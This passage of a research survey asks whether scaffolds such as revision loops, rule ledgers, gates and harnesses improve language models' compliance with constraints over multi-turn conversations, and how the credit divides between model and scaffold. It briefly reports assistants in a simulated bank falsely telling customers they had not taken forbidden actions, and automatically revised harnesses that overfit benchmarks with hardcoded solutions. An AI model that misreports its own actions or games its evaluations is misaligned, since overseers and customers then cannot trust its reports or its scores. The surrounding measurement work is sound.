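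2. Give the bare model the same total number of tokens as the loop, and let it use them for longer reasoning or extra drafts, since a larger budget can raise compliance by itself, as Vasileva's planning test showed.
3. Grade the replies with checks that the loop has never used, as Jain did with hidden acceptance tests. Programs can count words and search the refund log. A judge for warmth should be a different model from the one in the loop, and should first prove itself on replies known to pass or fail. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints in conversations, tested four candidate judges in this way. The shop should also remove signs of the scaffold before grading, so that the judge can't tell which replies came from the loop.
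4. Report the strict pass rate together with a separate rating of how well each reply deals with the customer's problem. Add some requests without the constraints, to see what obeying them costs, and read a sample of the replies that passed.
5. Run the whole comparison several times on enough requests, so that ordinary variation between runs, which Liu and Han measured, isn't mistaken for an effect of the loop. For a model that succeeds 90% of the time, Gringras calculated that 500 questions per set-up would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 6 points. Detecting a smaller change takes more.

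The margin in the first step also helps the shop interpret a disappointing result. A small test may find no significant difference because it is small, so to conclude that the loop makes no important difference, the shop needs a confidence interval that lies entirely within its margin. Gringras could conclude that ReAct's average effect was too small to matter, even though it was statistically significant, because its 90% interval ran from −1.2 to −0.3 points, well within the margin of 2 points either way.

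Gringras's study doesn't meet every requirement of the design either. It ran each question once per model and set-up, and it allowed the scaffolds several calls but the bare model only one. Extra computation would normally favour the scaffolds, so it probably doesn't explain the loss from map-reduce. But it could have hidden a slightly larger loss from ReAct or the multi-agent scaffold, which a comparison with a bare model given the same computation would have revealed.

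## Whether the gains last in natural conversations

Most of the gains described so far come from single requests that give the model all its constraints at once, but customers rarely write that way. Dana might first complain about the kettle, then in her third message ask for bullet points because she is reading on her phone. Later she might ask for numbered steps instead, digress to ask about a toaster, return to the refund, and mention that she is now at her desk and ordinary sentences are fine. The model should then stop applying her earlier formatting requests while still following the shop's own rules.

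A single request can't show whether a model will later drop a rule that still applies (a failure of persistence) or obey one that has been withdrawn (relapse). A scaffold that prevents one of these failures can make the other more common.

### Constraints that accumulate

Two benchmarks from 2024 test constraints over more than one request. SysBench measures how consistently a model follows its system prompt, and Multi-IF extends IFEval to three turns, adding constraints as the conversation continues and withdrawing none. Varshney and Yadav (2026) report in *StateWise* that Llama 3.1 8B met all its constraints in 73.5% of Multi-IF's English conversations at the first turn, 55.7% at the second and 40.0% at the third.

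A growing list of constraints could explain all of this drop, even though it looks like the model is losing track of the conversation. If each turn adds constraints as hard as those of the first, the product rule predicts 0.735<sup>2</sup> = 54% at the second turn and 0.735<sup>3</sup> = 40% at the third. To show that the conversation itself does harm, a test has to give the model the same requirements both in one message and spread over several.

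### Requirements that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran this comparison on 15 models. They split 600 instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code, querying a database and solving school mathematics problems, into pieces. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get his snowballs ready, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 an hour, that he needs 60 and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

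On average, models lost 39% of their single-message score when the instruction was split across several messages. They kept 95% of that score when they received the same pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording explains little of the loss. In the split version, the models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and then stick with it. The score a model reached in its best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between its good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points.

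These scores measure whether the final answer is right, which isn't quite the same as following constraints, though many of the pieces are requirements. Two of the remedies that Laban and colleagues tried are simple ledgers. One repeats all the earlier pieces in every new user message, and the other adds a recap of all the pieces at the end. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
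|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the earlier pieces recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o mini and 18% for GPT-4o. The recap recovered about half, but a real scaffold couldn't copy it exactly, because it has no way to identify the last message in advance. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) add in the later version of the paper that the recap also included the fact that the model's previous answers were wrong, which a scaffold could determine only with a good verifier. A system prompt warning the model that the user would probably reveal the task in stages raised scores by only about 1%.

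The recap contains the same information as the list of pieces in one message but scored 14 to 18 points lower. The main difference is the failed conversation before the recap. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to gather their requirements into one instruction and start a new conversation. A scaffold could do this automatically.

The model's own earlier replies may be part of what makes the old conversation harmful. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same tasks with five models, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The researchers took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last one again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average. In a smaller sample, placeholders as long as the original replies gave almost the same gain as short ones, so the benefit didn't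 come from shortening the conversation.

Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, though most replacements changed nothing. With about six replacements per conversation, some improvements would occur by luck, but in a check on one model, editing helped more than rerunning the conversation. A scaffold that could identify which reply to delete could therefore help considerably. Deleting every reply helps only a little, perhaps because the user's requirements remain scattered across the conversation.

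Newer models still have trouble when users change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested conversations in which users revise details or switch to a different request. Accuracy fell by up to roughly 30% relative to the single-message version. Training can also help. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) trained a model to hold back from answering when it lacked information, which raised its results on Laban's tests from 62.6% to 75.1%.

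### A ledger that records withdrawals

Repeating everything the user has said also repeats the rules they have since withdrawn. Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, describes a system called ReBIND that keeps track of both. It needs no access to the model's weights and works as follows:

1. Each constraint becomes an entry in a ledger, with its wording, a program that checks it and a history of what the system has tried.
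2. When the user withdraws a constraint, the system marks the entry with a "tombstone". The record stays, but the constraint no longer applies.
3. Before the model answers, the system compiles the ledger into a single request, made up of the task and a numbered list of the constraints in force. This replaces the conversation.
4. To find out which constraints influence the output, the system can generate answers with and without each one. This is ablation.
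5. If a constraint isn't working, the system tries a repair. It can repeat the constraint at the end of the request, reword it as a command, add an example, write the opening of the answer itself, or report the violation and ask for another attempt.
6. The system then tests again. It keeps the repair if compliance improves enough, and undoes it if another constraint suffers.

In the ablation step, the system replaces the constraint with neutral text of the same length in the same place, so that only the content changes. If *S* is the full request and *S* ⊖ *C* is the request with constraint *C* replaced, the effect of *C* is

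$$B_C = \Pr(\text{pass} \mid S) - \Pr(\text{pass} \mid S \ominus C)$$

where "pass" means that the answer satisfies the program for *C*. ReBIND treats a pass rate of 80% or more as high and an effect within 20 points of zero as no effect. It samples until it is confident of both, or gives up after 30 pairs of answers. The table shows how it would classify some invented results.

| Passes with constraint | Passes with neutral text | Diagnosis | Response |
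|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20% | Adopted | Deliver the answer |
| 95% | 93% | Redundant | Deliver the answer |
| 50% | 10% | Too weak | Add an example or write the opening |
| 10% | 8% | Inert | Repeat at the end or reword |
| 40% | 75% | Harmful | Undo the last rewording |

A shop's ban on the word "unfortunately" could easily be redundant, because a model told to sound warm may rarely use it anyway. A pass rate alone wouldn't show this.

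Zhu tested the system on 67 small programming tasks. The scripted user asks for several extra functions, each with a given name, and later cancels one of them. Without a ledger, Qwen3 8B still wrote the cancelled function in 1.1% of cases when the user had asked for two extra functions, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. In one answer, it wrote the function with a comment inside marking it as removed. With the compiled request, none of the 2,968 answers contained the cancelled function.

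Zero relapse is almost guaranteed if the ledger is correct, because the compiled request doesn't mention the cancelled function and a model is very unlikely to invent one with exactly that name. Keeping the ledger correct is the difficult part in practice. Scripts that add and cancel functions in fixed phrases hardly test this, since a real user might only write "actually, forget the second one".

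A simpler remedy is to leave the conversation as it is and add a sentence about the withdrawal. Zhu compared several versions, including an irrelevant sentence of similar length as a control.

| What Qwen3 8B received | Relapse |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13.5% |
| Conversation and an irrelevant note | 14.0% |
| Conversation and a note about the withdrawal | 8.7% |
| Conversation and a note with a positive replacement for the rule | 4.7% |
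| Compiled request | 0% |

A single sentence achieved between a third and two thirds of the full effect while adding very few tokens. Compiling the request lowered the score for the constraints in force by 3.4 points, and 6.0% of the answers could not be read as code, compared with 0.2% for the plain conversation. Compiling also used 1.49 times as many tokens per task, and adding ablation raised that to about 15 times.

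The more elaborate parts of ReBIND did not justify their added complexity. With the compiled request, the final pass rate was 91.0% with plain retries and 89.3% when repairs were chosen by the kind of violation, a difference that could be chance. Ablation was better at predicting relapses. Given a conversation that later relapsed and one that did not, its results ranked the first as riskier about 90% of the time.

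The ledger also helped in a revision loop. Relapse was 25.0% when the verifier checking the answers had no information about withdrawals, and 2.5% when it used the ledger. A company that already runs a revision loop could get most of the benefit by keeping the verifier's list of rules up to date.

Whether a company needs this scaffolding depends on its model. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, never relapsed in about 600 answers each without a ledger. The compiled request led Kimi to return so many empty answers that Zhu could not use the results. The experiment is also a weak test of persistence, because Qwen3 8B already met 98% of the constraints in force, most of which were very easy.

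### Persistence over eight turns

Varshney and Yadav tested both failures in conversations where the model had to reply along the way. Their scripts last four to eight turns, and half include a digression. The user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. Programs check every reply. They count a withdrawn rule towards relapse only if the model would rarely follow it by accident.

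Llama 3.1 8B followed 88.7% of the constraints in force at the first turn and 65.3% at the eighth, with a drop at every turn. The growing number of constraints explains only part of this decline. No more than three applied at once, and at the rate of decline in Vasileva's data, going from one constraint to three would lower 88.7% to about 75%. Relapse stayed between 9% and 13% throughout.

The easiest ledger to set up is one that the model writes itself. Varshney and Yadav told Llama to begin each reply with a list of the rules in force and the rules withdrawn. Persistence fell from 79.3% to 58.7%, relapse rose from 10.9% to 16.2%, and the share of conversations without any failure fell from 27.5% to 8.8%. The list was correct only 0.3% of the time. Llama omitted rules, confused one kind with another and invented some from the content of the task. A stronger model would presumably write a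 better list, but developers should still check the lists before relying on them.

They also tried a perfect ledger, which software compiled from the script and added to every user message. The table compares this approach with models they trained. The comparison used 300 conversations, which included kinds of rules the training had not covered.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Persistence | Relapse | Conversations without a failure |
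|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| Original model with ledger of active rules | 87.7% | 14.8% | 39.0% |
| Trained to track its rules | 85.3% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| Also trained against relapse (StateWise) | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% |
| Halfway between original and StateWise weights | 88.5% | 15.2% | 41.3% |

The ledger improved persistence by 8 to 13 points across two models, several sets of conversations and different phrasings of the rules. It did little to reduce relapse, probably because the prompt still contained the old conversation, including the withdrawn rule. ReBIND eliminated relapse by removing that conversation. But a scaffold that replaces the conversation can lose information that the ledger doesn't cover, such as the photo Dana sent of her kettle.

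Also listing the withdrawn rules, under a heading that said not to follow them, raised relapse to 38.0%. Varshney and Yadav conclude that any prominent mention of a withdrawn rule prompts a model of this size to obey it. Zhu's note about a withdrawal had the opposite effect, but the experiments used different models and rules. Zhu also added one sentence before a single answer, while the StateWise ledger repeated its whole list at every turn. The safest approach in both experiments is to tell the model only which rules apply now.

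Using the ledger takes two skills, tracking the rules and following only the current ones, and training the model in the first did not improve the second. After this training, the model wrote a perfectly correct list, including the withdrawn rules, in 92% of turns with familiar kinds of rule, but it followed withdrawn rules almost twice as often as before. Training a model to obey constraints, even in single requests, also made it more likely to obey withdrawn ones. Varshney and Yadav therefore added a training stage that used 931 pairs of the model's own replies. In most pairs, one reply followed a withdrawn rule and the other was correct, and the training made the model more likely to give the correct one.

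The resulting model relapsed less than the original model with the ledger, but also persisted less. With familiar kinds of rule, it did better on both measures, with 90.4% persistence against 89.0% and 4.2% relapse against 8.4%. The two had similar shares of flawless conversations with unfamiliar rules, and the difference in the table could be due to chance. Training also lowered the model's score on the third turn of Multi-IF from 40.0% to 33.6%. Averaging the trained and original weights removed that loss but brought relapse back to about its original level.

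A real ledger would do worse than the one in the table, because a system would have to work out from the conversation which rules apply. Even the trained model wrote the correct list in only half of the turns when some of the rules were unfamiliar. The perfect ledger raised persistence to almost 88%, but 61% of conversations still contained at least one failure, because each conversation has about six turns in which the model can fail.

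Training raised persistence by 4 to 9 points at every depth, but persistence still fell as depth increased. The averages for the ledger don't show whether the ledger slows this decline or only starts it from a higher level, which matters for conversations of 30 or 40 turns. Adherence also declined in McMillan's coding sessions, even though the rule stayed in the prompt throughout. This suggests that keeping a rule available is not enough, though a ledger also puts the rule next to the latest message.

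A gate can check the log of credit offers as easily after forty messages as after two, so it doesn't have this problem. Ledgers are therefore most useful for constraints that gates can't cover, such as style, and for those that customers set.

### Scripts, simulated users and real people

None of these tests is very natural. Zhu's scripts contain only user messages, and the model answers once at the end, so it never follows the rule before the user withdraws it. Varshney and Yadav's rules are all about format and are written from templates. *SimulatorArena* (2025) criticises multi-turn benchmarks with pre-written user messages for producing unnatural and shallow conversations. A scripted user doesn't react when the model asks a question or makes a mistake.

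The simulated user in Laban and colleagues' experiment reacts to the model, but always supplies everything the model needs by the last turn. The researchers describe the experiment as a stress test, not a measurement of natural dialogue, and expect real conversations to go worse because real users misunderstand terms, get frustrated and give up. But the simulated user reveals one small fact at a time, which makes it harder to help than many real users.

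A direct comparison supports the suspicion that simulated users are too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the customer in 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark used in the gate experiments. The simulated customers were too cooperative, too similar in style and rarely frustrated or ambiguous. They gave more favourable feedback than people did, and agents succeeded more often with them.

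The success rates reported for gates are therefore probably higher than a company would see with real customers. The reported gains from adding gates could be too high or too low, because the agents with and without gates dealt with the same easy customers. A gate would have more to block if a frustrated customer kept pressing for a forbidden refund, but it might never get the facts it needs from a vague customer.

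Models also do worse later in exchanges based on real questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses threads of patients' questions, GPT-5's answers scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question and 59.0 on later ones, while GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. These scores measure the quality of the answers, not compliance, and the drop may be because follow-up questions are harder.

Longer conversations don't always make models less accurate. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, asked three small models a yes-or-no question after up to 20 turns of other conversation. In most combinations of model and conversation, accuracy rose with length or showed no clear trend. Accuracy fell most clearly in Qwen2.5 7B, when the earlier turns pushed it towards the wrong answer. A conversation's content seems to matter more than its length, which fits Li and colleagues'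 finding that only some earlier replies do damage.

Users report that AI tools drop constraints they had earlier followed. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) examines 18 public accounts of work with AI tools, most about building software. In one, a user told the tool to store amounts of money as whole numbers. The tool complied, but went back to fractions when it later regenerated the code. The user understood little of the code and noticed only because fractional amounts appeared in the application.

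Sato then tried to reproduce this with Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5. He gave each model the same rule about money, followed it with an unrelated request, and then asked for the full code. The models followed the rule in all 15 trials he could judge, and in all 8 he could judge of a second version, where he asked the model to reorganise the code in between. With so few trials, the true failure rate in the first version could be as high as 18%. The tests also used one short file and a handful of turns, while the users had worked on larger projects for much longer, mostly with older models. A scaffold tested only on short conversations may therefore show no benefit because the model has not yet started breaking the rule.

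### Testing a ledger in real use

ReBIND and StateWise ran their ledgers only on scripted conversations. Sato proposes one for real users, but nobody has built it. It would record a rule once the user confirms that an output satisfies it, whereas ReBIND records a rule as soon as it is stated. Each rule would come with a check where possible. If a later output broke a rule, the system would describe the visible effect to the user, such as "prices now show fractions of a cent", because many users can't read the code. Users could also delete rules and see when each one was added.

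Sato compared this design with two research prototypes and with the documentation of ten features in current coding tools, such as instruction files and automatic memories. None was documented to meet all four requirements. The ten features store rules as text for the model to read, and none reports when a later output breaks a rule, so users have to notice lost constraints themselves.

The shop could gather better evidence from its own customers. It could start by reading a few hundred past conversations and counting how often customers set, change or withdraw a rule, because a ledger would help little if they rarely do. It could then randomly assign new conversations to run with or without the ledger, and compare persistence and relapse turn by turn. Replaying old conversations with the ledger added would be easier but less reliable. The recorded customer messages stay the same in a replay,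 as Li and colleagues point out about their own method, but a real customer would have responded to the new replies.

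## How much of a gain belongs to the scaffold and how much to the model

Suppose the shop's trial shows that conversations go better with the ledger. The trial compares two scaffolds on one model, so it can't show whether another model would gain as much, or whether the shop could switch models and do without the ledger. A crossed design, which runs every model in every scaffold several times, can answer both questions because researchers can compare scaffolds on the same model and models in the same scaffold.

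### Dividing up the variation

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, such as finding a drug dose in a long patient history or resolving an insurance denial in a browser. They ran every combination three times. If *y*<sub>mhσ</sub> is the average score of model *m* in harness *h* on run *σ*, they write it as

$$y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$$

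Here *μ* is the average of all the scores. The model effect *α* is the difference between the model's average and *μ*, and the harness effect *β* is the same for the harness. The interaction *γ* is the difference between a model-harness pair's average and *μ* + *α* + *β*. The residual *ε* is run-to-run noise, the difference between a single run's score and its pair's average.

Squaring each kind of effect and adding up the squares shows how much variation it causes. With *M* models, *H* harnesses and *S* runs of each pair, the sums are

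$$SS_M = HS\sum_m \alpha_m^2, \quad SS_H = MS\sum_h \beta_h^2, \quad SS_{MH} = S\sum_{m,h}\gamma_{mh}^2, \quad SS_E = \sum_{m,h,\sigma}\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}^2$$

If every pair has the same number of runs, the four sums add up to the total variation in the scores, and dividing each by the total gives its share. In MedicalHarness, the model accounted for an average of 58% of the variation over four kinds of task, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12% and noise for 18%.

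Jain's experiment with GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol is small enough to work through by hand. These are its success rates:

| | Bare | With harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| Sol | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.65 | 1.0 | 0.825 |

Luna's average is 0.175 below the overall average of 0.825, and Sol's is 0.175 above it. The average for the bare models is also 0.175 below the overall average, and the average with the harness is 0.175 above it. If the effects of model and harness added up, bare Luna would score 0.825 − 0.175 − 0.175 = 0.475. It scored 0.3, so the interaction between model and harness is −0.175 for bare Luna, and it has the same size for the other three combinations. The model, the harness and their interaction therefore each account for a third of the variation among the four rates.

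If Luna is replaced with a second strong model that succeeds 90% of the time with or without the harness, all the variation is between the models, and the harness's share is zero. If Sol is replaced instead with another model that has Luna's rates, the harness's share is 100%. The harness is the same in all three cases, so its share applies only to the models and scaffolds in the test and can't be generalized to scaffolding as a whole.

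The shares also don't show which change deserves credit for an improvement. The success rate rises by 70 points whether a company adds the harness to Luna, switches from bare Luna to bare Sol, or does both. A company that does both could credit the whole gain to whichever change it made first. It could also split the credit equally, but that would hide that either change alone would have been enough.

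### Why the published shares differ

The harness's share of the variation in results can depend on which models are compared. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in five harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. An attempt passed only if it met every correctness and safety requirement. Among the 18 models that ran in all five harnesses, the median gap was 47.9 points between the best and worst model and 8.3 points between the best and worst harness. Among the five best models, the gaps were 7.9 points between models and 9.6 points between harnesses. By the formulas above, the harness accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the published pass rates among all 18 models and 40% among the top five.

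*ShellBench* therefore partly supports both sides. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues that harnesses often cause at least as much variation as models, but limits this claim to long tasks and frontier models of comparable strength. According to Wang and colleagues, that paper reports 7.8 times as much variance from the harness as from the model, for three frontier models in three configurations of one harness. In MedicalHarness, where the models varied more in ability, the ratio of harness to model variance was between 0.18 and 0.64.

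The same explanation reconciles two studies that seem to contradict each other. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, each in a shared harness and in the harness built by the model's maker. The range of estimated effects was 5.2 times as wide for models as for harnesses (45 points against 9). In *DeltaScience* (2026), which tests agents on scientific problems, moving the model HY4 from one harness to another raised its score by 11.0 points, while changing the model within a harness made a difference of only 5.1 points in one case and 6.0 in another.

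Shi and colleagues' models ranged from the very small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, so a wide range of results was to be expected. The model changes in DeltaScience were much smaller, such as from HY4 Flash to HY4. Only HY4 ran in two harnesses, so the 11-point difference may be specific to that model. Part of the difference came from timeouts, which ended 15% of HY4's runs in the worse harness and 6% in the better one. Without those runs, the difference was 8.6 points.

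Public leaderboards rarely test every model with every scaffold, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. The analysis used an item response model, a method from educational testing in which the chance of solving a task depends on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. Ability was the sum of effects for the language model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. Across all runs, the scaffold accounted for 38% of the variance in ability.

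However, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran with only one model. If a company submits its own model in its own scaffold, we can't tell from a good result which of the two was good. The statistical assumptions then largely determine how the credit is divided. Bulut therefore repeatedly removed runs until every remaining model had run in at least two scaffolds and every remaining scaffold had run with at least two models. In the 35 runs left, the scaffold's share was 14%.

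The smaller share is more trustworthy but imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Bulut's analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 is stronger evidence because it has far more overlap between models and scaffolds. It put the scaffold's share at 8%, with an interval from 4% to 14%. The table compares the shares in percent. Its last column combines the interaction with noise because most of these studies can't fully separate the two.

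| Source and sample | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, average of four kinds of task | 58 | 12 | 30 |
| Wang and colleagues, long patient histories only | 47 | 25 | 27 |
| Koc and colleagues, 18 models | 94 | less than 1 | 5 |
| Koc and colleagues, five best models | 19 | 40 | 41 |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, crossed runs | 81 | 14 | 5 |
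| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 88 | 8 | 4 |

In small tests, noise can also look like a scaffold effect. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. But each combination had only 15 tasks and one attempt at each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. If a model had a 50% chance of passing each task and ran four times in the same scaffold, its best and worst scores would differ by that much on average. Zhang and colleagues present the figures only as estimates because the noise was about as large as the differences.

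These studies compare one working scaffold with another, because an agent needs some scaffold to act. This limits their use in deciding whether to build a scaffold at all. If the choice of scaffold explains only a small share of the difference in results, the scaffolds tested were roughly interchangeable, but a model might still do worse without one.

### A crossed test of compliance

All of these studies mainly measure task success, and models that match on task success can still differ in compliance. In *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-Max solved 97.2% of ordinary tasks in the same harness, but their rates of causing harm differed by 39.3 points. The share of variation in task success attributed to the scaffold or the model therefore can't be assumed to hold for compliance.

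The closest experiment to the question here is by Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*. Four open models of moderate size acted as assistants in a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase European law, such as the 14-day right to withdraw from a loan. Each model handled 156 cases in each of five harnesses:

- In the pipeline, the bank's software looked up the relevant facts in advance, and the model decided what to do.
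- In the tool loop, the model looked up facts and took actions one step at a time, with the full manual in its prompt.
- The search harness was the tool loop without the manual, which the model had to search for the relevant rules.
- The memory harness was the tool loop with a long, harmless customer history added.
- The reviewer harness was the tool loop with a second copy of the model that approved or blocked each action and message.

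A program scored the action log and the messages. A case was correct if the assistant did everything the rules required and nothing they forbade, so refusing an allowed request counted as a failure. The table gives the percentage of correct cases.

| Model | Pipeline | Tool loop | Search | Memory | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5 | 84.6 | 89.7 | 85.9 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5 | 88.5 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
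| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 91.7 | 89.7 | 82.1 | 88.5 | 93.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 91.7 | 92.3 |

Qwen was the best of the four models with the reviewer and the worst when it had to search for the rules. The harness made no detectable difference to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. By the formulas above, the model accounts for 25% of the variation in the table, the harness for 33%, and interaction and noise for 42%. Huyut's test for an interaction fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07), so the evidence that the harnesses suit different models is only suggestive. The models were also similar in strength, and including a much weaker one would probably have increased the model's share.

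The 33% is a share of the variation between 20 averages. The harness accounts for only 0.3% of the variation between individual cases, most of which has other causes, such as some cases being harder than others. The 0.5% scaffold share in *Safety Under Scaffolding* is similarly low because it is a share of the variation in outcomes across different benchmarks. A harness can therefore account for a tiny share of the variation and still make a difference that matters to a bank, such as the 11.5 points between Qwen's best and worst harness.

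In 26% of the violations, the assistant told the customer that it had not taken the forbidden action. Someone who read only the conversation would have counted those cases as correct refusals, so a bank that tests such a system should read the action log. Two language models identified the false denials, with a human check, and Huyut treats this part of the analysis as exploratory.

*OctoBench* also measures compliance in several scaffolds, but it doesn't isolate their effect because each scaffold ran different tasks. Ding and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 met every requirement in 40% of tasks in the scaffold Droid and 28% in Claude Code, while the other seven models did worse in Droid. The published averages imply that about four fifths of the 217 tasks ran in Claude Code and only about 13 in Droid. With so few tasks in Droid, the choice of tasks could easily explain why Opus did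 better there and the other models did worse.

### What else changes with the scaffold

Even a fully crossed design can show that one scaffold did better than another but not why, because scaffolds often differ in several ways at once.

A scaffold may do better simply because it uses more tokens. Huyut's reviewer used about 1.8 times as much input as the plain tool loop, and the experiment didn't give the tool loop comparable extra computation. Vasileva's test of output budgets showed that more computation can raise compliance by itself, but it isn't always the explanation. In *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much to run in the harness Nanobot as in OpenClaw, and completed fewer tasks in full. In MedicalHarness, the best harness for a given model and kind of task also used the fewest tokens in only 3 of 20 cases.

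One scaffold may also give the model information that another does not. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office assistants, compared four models in their native harnesses and in OpenClaw, which works with many models. Task success was 2 to 29 points higher in the native harnesses. When both harnesses had the same written instructions and descriptions of useful skills, the difference was at most 6 points. Most of the native harnesses' advantage apparently came from information that a developer could copy into any prompt. With the same information, rates of unsafe actions differed between harnesses by no more than 3 points for every model except Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, whose native harness had a safety check that let actions through when the check itself failed.

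Training a model inside a particular scaffold makes it harder to tell how much of a gain comes from each. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in one scaffold, ZeroClaw, and then running it in two others. The table shows the percentage of tasks it solved on the first attempt.

| Training | In ZeroClaw | In OpenClaw | In Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
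| In ZeroClaw only | 46.0 | 14.7 | 16.8 |
| In all three harnesses | 48.5 | 20.9 | 32.5 |

After training, the model gained 13.5 points in ZeroClaw, the harness it had trained in, but only 3.3 and 4.6 points in the others. ZeroClaw's lead over OpenClaw therefore grew from 21 points to 31, although neither harness had changed. The extra ten points came from the new weights, but someone who tested only the trained model would credit the larger lead to ZeroClaw or to a good match between the model and ZeroClaw.

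Commercial models don't consistently do better in their native harnesses. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve an agent's harness, models did better in their native harness than in OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons, and better than in the simpler mini-swe-agent in only 6 of 20. Arjmandi also found no overall advantage for native harnesses. One possible reason is that developers train their models in several harnesses. In *OpenForgeRL*, training this way improved results in all three harnesses.

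Developers can also adapt the scaffold to the model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) describes software that does this over a few hundred practice runs on security tasks. Gemma 4 31B's success rate rose by 32.2 points with the harness adapted to it and by 24.5 points with one adapted to a different model. The second gain probably came from generally useful repair procedures in that harness, but the same harness lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points.

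Automatic improvement can also overfit a scaffold to the test. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined harnesses that software had repeatedly revised to raise their scores, and attributed 89% of the gain, on average, to overfitting. Some of the revised harnesses had solutions written into their code, and the most extreme ones no longer called the language model at all. In a crossed test on the same benchmark, the overfitted gain would count toward the scaffold, but it would disappear on unfamiliar tasks.

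A scaffold can also legitimately perform most of a task, which makes models look alike. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark on collecting trade records from an unreliable data service. In the original scaffold, software retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Seven models submitted exactly the same data, so the model's share of the variation was zero. When the models had to do these steps themselves, their scores ranged from 0 to a perfect 1. A perfect gate for the refund rule would also hide differences between models. Every model behind it would have a violation rate of zero, so a test of the gated systems would not distinguish a model that always offers credit first from one that the gate has to stop every day.

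### Removing one component at a time

To find out which part of a scaffold causes a gain, researchers remove one component and leave everything else the same. Wang and colleagues built a simple harness with three components they could switch off. One summarised old parts of the history when it grew too long, one kept a written plan in the model's context, and one listed every tool directly so that the model didn't have to search for them. The table shows how removing each component changed the average score of two models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

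| | Qwen3.6 35B: patient histories | Qwen3.6 35B: browser tasks | GPT-OSS-120B: patient histories | GPT-OSS-120B: browser tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with all components | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Without summaries | −0.12 | −0.39 | +0.06 | −0.17 |
| Without the plan | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| Without direct tools | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.15 |

Summaries mattered most on browser tasks, because without them the history exceeded the limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 attempts. The plan made no difference to Qwen's browser score, but without it GPT-OSS stopped after a median of 63 steps instead of 176.5. GPT-OSS's browser results varied a lot between runs, so its exact losses are uncertain. Even so, the comparison is more useful to a developer than the harness's total share, because it suggests keeping the summaries for both models and the plan for GPT-OSS.

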